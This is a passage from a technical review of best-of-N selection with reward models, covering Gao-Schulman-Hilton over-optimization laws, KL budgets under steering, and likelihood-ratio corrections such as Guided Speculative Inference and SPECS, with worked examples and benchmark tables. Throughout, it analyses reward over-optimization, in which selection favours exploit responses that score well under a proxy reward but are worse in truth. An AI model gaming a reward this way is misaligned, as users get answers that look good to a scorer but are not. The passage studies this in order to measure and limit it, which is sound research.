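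These results matter for best-of-N mainly because they show how much q can vary while the model and the question stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 346 questions correctly when given random documents and 41% when the documents contained the answer. No single ratio between q and p could describe such a system. Neither study examines the effect of then selecting among N responses. A reward model that penalizes harm might pick the refusals, while one that rewards detailed, well-sourced answers might pass over them.

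### Changing the base model

The classic measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model supplied the true reward, and they trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. For best-of-N, they found that true reward follows

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

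where R is the improvement over the unselected model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), so a larger β relative to α means an earlier peak. They chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions at up to N = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers overall and gained less from selection, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. They calculated KL from N with the usual formula, so the true reward also peaked at almost the same N.

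The theory can accommodate this result, even though its best N depends on the model that supplies the draws. The equation that Khalaf and colleagues use to find the best N depends only on how true reward varies with a response's proxy percentile. Adding a constant to true reward at every percentile, or multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves the solution unchanged. A larger model that improves good and bad responses alike, and has a smaller spread between them, would therefore gain less from selection but still peak at the same N. This would fit what Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw, although two models from one family are weak evidence. The steering in the three-answer example is different because it makes exploits much more common among the top-scoring responses.

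Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They sampled about 20,000 responses to each question from five base models and selected among them with four existing reward models, using N up to 8,192. For the four base models with tabulated results, the table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed accuracy on GSM8K relative to one response from the same model.

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
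|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

The reward model determined whether selection helped, and the base model mostly affected the size of the change. OASST, the smallest reward model, lowered accuracy for every base model, and the other three raised it for all of them. Much of the difference between rows comes from how much room there was to improve. Mistral-7B could make a relative gain of 63.7% only because it started at 61% accuracy or lower, whereas a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most about 5%.

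OASST's scores were still useful, since InferenceTimePessimism used them to achieve average gains of 0.3% to 5.2% on the same four models. Best-of-N had optimized them too heavily at N = 8,192.

The peak in N moved across combinations of task, base model and reward model. Some curves rose and then fell, while others kept rising up to the largest N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was more familiar with the kind of responses being scored when the curves kept rising. This agrees with the theory, in which a smaller reward error allows a larger N. But they plot the curves without listing where each one peaks, so the results don't give a clean estimate of how far a new base model shifts the peak when the reward model stays the same.

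Selection can stay reliable when the base model changes. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to read a set of candidate solutions and pick the best, using problems that the model writing the candidates solves at most half the time. The improvement carried over to candidates from stronger models than those used in training. The selectors learned from automatic checks of correctness, so this result is encouraging for math and code but is weaker evidence about rewards based on human preferences.

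### When the KL axis leaves out steering

Because Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated KL from N, every curve in their charts starts at zero KL. This is harmless when one model supplies all the draws, since the axis is then another way of writing N. But if a developer adds a steered model's results to the same chart, that curve also starts at zero, although steering has already moved the model away from p. The three-answer example shows how misleading this can be.

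| | Draws from p | Draws from q |
|---|---|---|
| Best N | about 390 | 8 |
| KL at the best N, by the usual formula | 4.97 | 1.20 |
| Actual KL from p at the best N | 4.44 | 4.25 |
| True reward at the best N | 0.952 | 0.897 |

By the formula, the steered model seems to over-optimize after only a quarter as much KL, but the two peaks are almost in the same place when KL is measured from p.

The choice of axis also affects how a KL budget works. Suppose a developer finds the peak for p and allows the same KL after steering. If KL is calculated with the formula, the budget still allows N = 390, where almost every output of best-of-N from q is an exploit. If KL is measured as the actual distance from p, the budget is 4.44 nats, which allows N = 9 and gives a true reward of 0.896, almost the best that q can achieve.

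This near-perfect transfer is partly due to the choice of example. Both systems return G most of the time at their best N, and any system that always returned G would be log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats from p, however it was built. Steering can also change things that neither reward measures. If p answers in French once in a million times, a prompt that asks for French adds about 14 nats without making the answers any better or worse. A budget of 4.44 nats would then rule out every value of N, including 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization for much the same reason. Some changes increase KL without affecting reward, and small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior a lot.

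Their law also does not describe how the peak depends on the amount of reward model training data. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with log M, which is only about 2.3 more nats for ten times as much data. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

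In those experiments, the responses used to train the reward models came from one fixed model, and K was measured from that same model. Steering would change both halves of the formula, because it uses some of K before selection begins and can make the existing comparisons less relevant. The theory behind the law treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses they don't include. If a prompt produced only responses outside the comparisons, selection would bring no expected gain at any N. This is too pessimistic, since real reward models do generalize to new text, but a developer who counts all M comparisons after steering is assuming perfect generalization.

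## Experiments that correct for the proposal with likelihood ratios

A few research groups have combined best-of-N with importance weights. Most want to save time by having a small model q write candidates for a large model p. They correct toward a tilted version of p, which they approximate with soft best-of-N.

### Soft best-of-N and its target

Written out, the tilted distribution is

t(y) = p(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z

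Here β is the scale, and Z is the average of e^(βr) under p. Of all distributions at the same KL from p, t has the highest average reward. Nobody can sample from t directly, because that would require summing p(y) e^(βr(y)) over every possible response. Soft best-of-N draws N responses from p and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βr), so β corresponds to the inverse temperature λ.

For a fixed β, the output approaches t as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound that amounts to

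KL(t‖output) ≤ log(1 + χ²(t‖p)/N)

and also proves that the distance can't in general shrink faster than 1/N.

The bound is only reassuring when selection is weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the output is within ε nats of t whenever β is at most log(1 + 4Nε). With 16 draws and ε = 0.1, that allows a β of 2, at which a response with reward 1 is only about seven times as likely to be picked as one with reward 0. A β of 20 would need more than a billion draws for the same ε.

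### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply soft best-of-N to a small model's candidates and correct for the substitution. They work on math and science problems, which the models solve in steps separated by blank lines. For each step:

1. The small model writes N candidates.
2. The reward model scores each candidate, and the large model computes the probability it would have given to that text.
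3. The system adjusts each reward to r + (1/β) log(p/q).
4. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × adjusted reward).
5. If the adjusted reward of that candidate is at least 0.5, the system keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes N new candidates, and soft best-of-N picks one by its ordinary reward.

The method saves time because the large model can score a finished text in one pass, but needs a separate pass for every token it writes. The adjustment in the third step is equivalent to an importance weight, since e^(β × adjusted reward) equals (p/q) e^(βr). Multiplying this by q, the probability of drawing the candidate, gives p e^(βr), which is the tilted distribution apart from the normalizing constant Z.

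Geuter and colleagues set β to 20, so a candidate loses half a point of reward if it is 22,000 times less likely under the large model than under the small one. In one of their examples, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 (it is about 5.42), and the reward model scored this step 0.998. The adjusted reward was 0.148, which means the step was about 24 million times less likely under the large model than under the small one. The system rejected it, and the large model wrote a correct step. The correction should catch this kind of mistake, because the reward model overrates it and the large model almost never makes it.

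The correction also helps in the three-answer example, if q stands for the small model and G and H score almost exactly the same.

| Selection among 16 draws from q, β = 20 | Probability of returning H |
|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | 15% |
| Soft best-of-N, uncorrected | 3.2% |
| Soft best-of-N, corrected | 1.2% |
| The target t | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing at random between G and H instead of always taking the top scorer. The threshold of 0.5 adds no protection here because H's adjusted reward, 0.77, is above it.

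### Testing the theorem

For rewards between 0 and 1, Geuter and colleagues prove that the corrected output, without the fallback to the large model, satisfies KL(t‖output) ≤ ε if

N ≥ [(χ²(p‖q) + 1) e^(2β) − 1] / (e^ε − 1)

The experiments set β = 20, so the factor e^(2β) is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. With a χ² of 2 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem requires about 7 × 10^18 candidates per step. The experiments used at most 256, for which the theorem guarantees only that the output is within about 36 nats of t.

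In an appendix on applying the theorem in practice, Geuter and colleagues write that the bound isn't necessarily tight and that they don't recommend using it to choose settings. They add that it can give practical values, and show that with a χ² of 2 and β = 1 it requires only about 201 candidates. The calculation is correct, but it assumes much weaker selection than they tested.

The enormous factor comes from the end of the proof, which replaces every reward with its worst case. An earlier line of the same proof gives a much better bound:

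KL(t‖output) ≤ log(1 + χ²(t‖q)/N)

This is the bound for ordinary soft best-of-N, with draws from q instead of p. In the three-answer example at N = 16 and β = 20, it gives 0.13 nats, while the published theorem gives 38. Drawing from p gives 1.96 nats, and matching the bound for q would take 43 times as many draws from p. So sampling from a steered proposal can approximate the reference model's tilted distribution better than sampling from the reference model itself, because steering has made high-reward answers common.

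For real models, χ²(t‖q) is hard to determine. Geuter and colleagues estimated χ²(p‖q) instead, using 64 candidates at each step of 50 math problems. The average was 1.5 for a pair of Qwen2.5-Math models and 3.9 for a pair of Qwen3 models, and the highest single-step estimates were 109 and 155, respectively. An average of 1.5 corresponds to an effective sample size of 40% of the draws, which is quite good. However, estimates from only 64 draws can miss the largest weights.

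The weights stay usable because the system corrects one step at a time. If ten steps were independent and each had an effective fraction of 40%, whole solutions would have an effective fraction of about one in 9,000. Choosing a candidate after each step prevents that collapse, but approximation errors still add up over the steps. Tilting each step separately gives a different distribution from tilting whole solutions, unless the step rewards have a special form.

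### What closeness to the target guarantees

The theorem averages over the target's responses, whereas the usual best-of-N bound averages over the output's. This matters for safety because the output can put 9.5% of its probability on responses that t almost never gives, even when KL(t‖output) is 0.1 nats.

A bound in the other direction would be more useful, since

KL(output‖p) = KL(output‖t) + β × (average reward of the output) − log Z

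In the three-answer example, the last two terms add up to at most 4.6 nats. *SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman et al., 2025) proves a bound on KL(output‖t) for a similar method, but the proof assumes an idealized reward model. The bound also contains e^(2β), multiplied by the square of a coverage term that combines the largest values of p/q and q/p.

Even a perfect correction would give a weaker safety guarantee than best-of-16 from p, which makes a response at most 16 times as likely as it is under p. The tilted distribution can make a response up to e^β/Z times as likely. This factor is 99 in the example and could approach 485 million at β = 20 if nearly all responses scored zero.

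### Did the correction improve the answers?

Geuter and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, using small models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters in place of large ones of 7 and 14 billion. The table gives the average accuracy and the time per reasoning step at N = 16.

| Source of candidates | Qwen2.5-Math | Time per step | Qwen3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, uncorrected | 57.8% | 0.52 s | 58.5% | 1.01 s |
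| Small model, corrected, with fallback | 60.0% | 0.72 s | 66.9% | 1.21 s |
| Large model | 62.1% | 0.94 s | 69.4% | 1.82 s |

The full method closed about half the gap between the small and large models for Qwen2.5-Math and three quarters of it for Qwen3. At N = 4 and N = 16, it accepted 77% to 92% of the small model's steps and cut the total time per problem by up to 28% compared with soft best-of-N from the large model. The saving disappears when N is large. At N = 256 with Qwen2.5-Math, each step took almost as long as with the large model, and the solutions had more steps.

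A single sample per step from the large Qwen3 model, without any selection, averaged 67.5%. The corrected method averaged 65.2% at N = 4 and 67.2% at N = 256, and took slightly longer per problem even at N = 4. A developer using Qwen3 would therefore have done at least as well with the large model alone and no selection. With Qwen2.5-Math, the corrected method beat a single sample from the large model by one to three points at N = 4 and above.

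Geuter and colleagues also ran the correction without the fallback. It did clearly worse than the full method, but the gap shrank as N grew. Its accuracy was still rising at N = 256, while the other methods had leveled off. This is the pattern to expect if importance weighting works but needs many candidates.

### Why the method needs a fallback

At N = 1, reweighting has no effect because the weight cancels when there is only one candidate. The full method still raised average accuracy from the small model's 50.4% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-Math, and from 51.5% to 61.5% for Qwen3. All of that gain came from the fallback, which rejects some steps and lets the large model rewrite them.

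The weights can't do this because they only compare candidates with each other. Even if the large model would almost never write any of the 16 candidates, the method still picks the one with the highest weight. The threshold uses the absolute size of the log-ratio, which normalizing the weights removes, so it detects some of the cases where the small model has missed most of what the large model would write.

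At N = 16 the system rejected 18% of steps for Qwen2.5-Math and 8.5% for Qwen3. Solutions averaged 11 and 28 steps respectively, so the large model rewrote about two steps per solution. These may well be the difficult steps, in which case the result could depend on them more than the high acceptance rate suggests.

The threshold also sometimes rejected a correct step because the large model would have worded it very differently. The theorem about closeness to t doesn't cover the system with the fallback. A second theorem does, by bounding the loss of true reward, but at β = 20 and N = 256 the bound is in the tens of millions, while the largest possible loss is 1.

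### Separating the correction from the switching

*SPECS* tests the likelihood ratio more cleanly. It uses the same adjusted reward, but starts with the large model and switches to the small one once a partial solution has a high ordinary reward. Cemri and colleagues also ran the method with parts removed. The table shows accuracy at N = 16 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | AMC23 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
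|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, uncorrected | 50.8% | 74.5% | 31.3% |
| Small model, corrected | 63.8% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| Switching, uncorrected | 48.6% | 74.5% | 33.1% |
| Switching, corrected (SPECS) | 68.3% | 81.0% | 44.0% |
| Large model | 68.3% | 75.5% | 43.7% |

With switching in place, removing the log-ratio lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 20 points. Correcting the small model alone raised its accuracy by 13 points on AMC23 and 8 on OlympiadBench but not at all on MATH500, with a similar pattern at N = 4 and N = 8. This second comparison isolates the effect of the correction less well, because the uncorrected version always kept the highest scorer while the corrected one chose at random.

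These test sets are small, with 40 problems from AMC23 and 100 from each of the others, so differences of a few points mean little. But the log-ratio helped in all nine comparisons with switching, which is good evidence that the benefit is real. Across the three test sets and three values of N, the large model still wrote 46% to 83% of the steps with the Qwen models and 78% to 98% with a pair of Llama models.

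These experiments all measure whether answers are correct, so they would reveal over-optimization. But neither study found a marked decline in accuracy at large N, with or without the correction, so we can't tell whether the correction would prevent one.

### Several draft models

A single small model may rarely generate some responses that the large model favors. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) draws candidates from several small models, so that only one of them needs to cover any given response.

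The experiments compare two ways of weighting the candidates. The simpler one divides p(y) by the probability of y under the model that generated it. The *balance heuristic* divides p(y) by the average of y's probabilities under all the small models. This is the same method as a defensive mixture, except that the mixture need not include p.

The two weights differ most when the small models assign very different probabilities to the same response. Suppose that p gives a response probability 0.1, one small model gives it 0.3, and another gives it 0.000001. If the second small model generates the response, the simpler weight is 100,000, which would overwhelm every other candidate. The balance heuristic gives it a weight of 0.67.

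Rowan and Khisti prove that the balance heuristic minimizes their bound on KL(t‖output) when each small model supplies the same number of candidates. For each response, a valid scheme divides a total share of one among the small models. The part of the bound that depends on these shares is

sum over y and i of m_i(y)² p(y)² / q_i(y)

where m_i is the share of small model i and q_i is its distribution. The balance heuristic makes m_i proportional to q_i. If another scheme changes each share by δ_i, the changes must add up to zero. Expanding the square then gives the balance heuristic's value, a cross term proportional to the sum of the δ_i, which vanishes, and a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Rowan and Khisti stress that minimizing the bound doesn't mean minimizing the KL itself. The bound also contains e^(2β), and they too use β = 20, so its numerical value is again no help.

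Their experiments kept the fallback and used three small Qwen2.5 models, specialized for math, general instructions and code, with a 7-billion-parameter math model as the target. The table shows the share of problems solved out of 100 from each benchmark.

| Total candidates | MMLU-Pro, one draft model | MMLU-Pro, three with balance heuristic | MATH-500, one draft model | MATH-500, three with balance heuristic |
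|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 42% | 88% | 82% |
| 12 | 44% | 45% | 86% | 85% |
| 48 | 44% | 52% | 89% | 89% |
| 192 | 52% | 44% | 87% | 87% |

With 100 problems, each MMLU-Pro figure has a standard error of about five points, so an eight-point lead at 48 candidates and an eight-point deficit at 192 are both compatible with no difference. Averaged over all seven pool sizes, the two methods were level on MMLU-Pro, and the single math model was ahead by about a point and a half on MATH-500. The three-model version got only a third of its candidates from the math specialist, so matching the single model is a mild success. The balance heuristic added 3% to 10% to the time per step. Rowan and Khisti did not test the three models without a correction, so their results don't show how much the weights contributed.

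### Correcting the search but not the output

Importance weights can also guide the steering itself. In *Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the vectors that a model's last layer turns into token probabilities. They score the resulting responses, shift the average noise toward the noise that produced high rewards, and repeat. Each round draws its noise from an already shifted distribution, and the weights used to compute the next shift correct for this. These weights are easy to compute exactly because the noise is Gaussian.

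The method returns the highest-scoring response from all the rounds, without weighting it. The output is therefore best-of-N from a changing steered proposal, and the correction doesn't restore any guarantee about p. The method's baseline isn't p either, because it always takes the most likely token after adding the noise. Kanai and colleagues report higher rewards than best-of-N for the same number of samples. Without a separate measure of quality, the higher rewards could reflect better answers or more successful exploits.

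### Correcting for a prompt or retrieved text

In principle, the same correction would work for a prompt. The developer rescores each response without the prompt and adjusts the response's reward by the resulting log-ratio. For retrieval, the developer rescores without the retrieved documents. If each candidate has its own documents, the balance heuristic requires scoring every response with every set of documents, which takes 256 passes for 16 candidates.

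Published tests of likelihood-ratio corrections on best-of-N are hard to find, for prompts or for retrieval. The closest precedent is *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), which is about recovering a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Chan and Cotterell sample programs from a language model with the examples in its prompt, then weight each program by its probability under the original prompt. Their target is the original distribution restricted to programs that fit the examples, which is a tilted distribution with a pass-or-fail reward and unlimited β. On the CodeARC benchmark, their method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model agent working alone, and control experiments indicated that the gains were partly due to the weights. But the method uses the weighted programs to choose which input to ask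 about next, so this is only indirect evidence about best-of-N.

The fallback threshold would cause trouble with many prompts. If the unprompted model answers in French once in a million times, a prompt that asks for French lowers every candidate's adjusted reward by about 0.7 points at β = 20. This would not affect the choice among 16 French answers, because they all lose the same amount. But all 16 would fail a threshold of 0.5, so the system would go back to the unprompted model and answer in English.

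With retrieval, the correction can remove the information that the developer wanted to add. Suppose a document contains a recent fact that the model states 95% of the time with the document and once in 100,000 times without it. A correct answer with a perfect reward of 1 then has an adjusted reward of 0.43, so the system would reject it and ask the model without the document. Dropping the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because if every other answer scores 0.5, the tilted distribution itself gives the correct answer only 18% of the time.

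A developer can avoid some of this by choosing a different p. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) use similar weights to make a model write sentences with a required grammatical structure. They note that the baseline model's prompt may include instructions, so a company could keep its tested system prompt in p and correct only for what a customer adds. For retrieval, p could include documents the company has checked, and the correction would then apply only to the unchecked ones.

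The correction is harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) approximates this average with a single sample of the reasoning. If a developer reused the reasoning that the steered model had written, the answer would often follow from it almost regardless of the prompt, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the correction would do almost nothing. Including the reasoning in the ratio would fix that, but the weight would then be a product over thousands of tokens and would probably degenerate.
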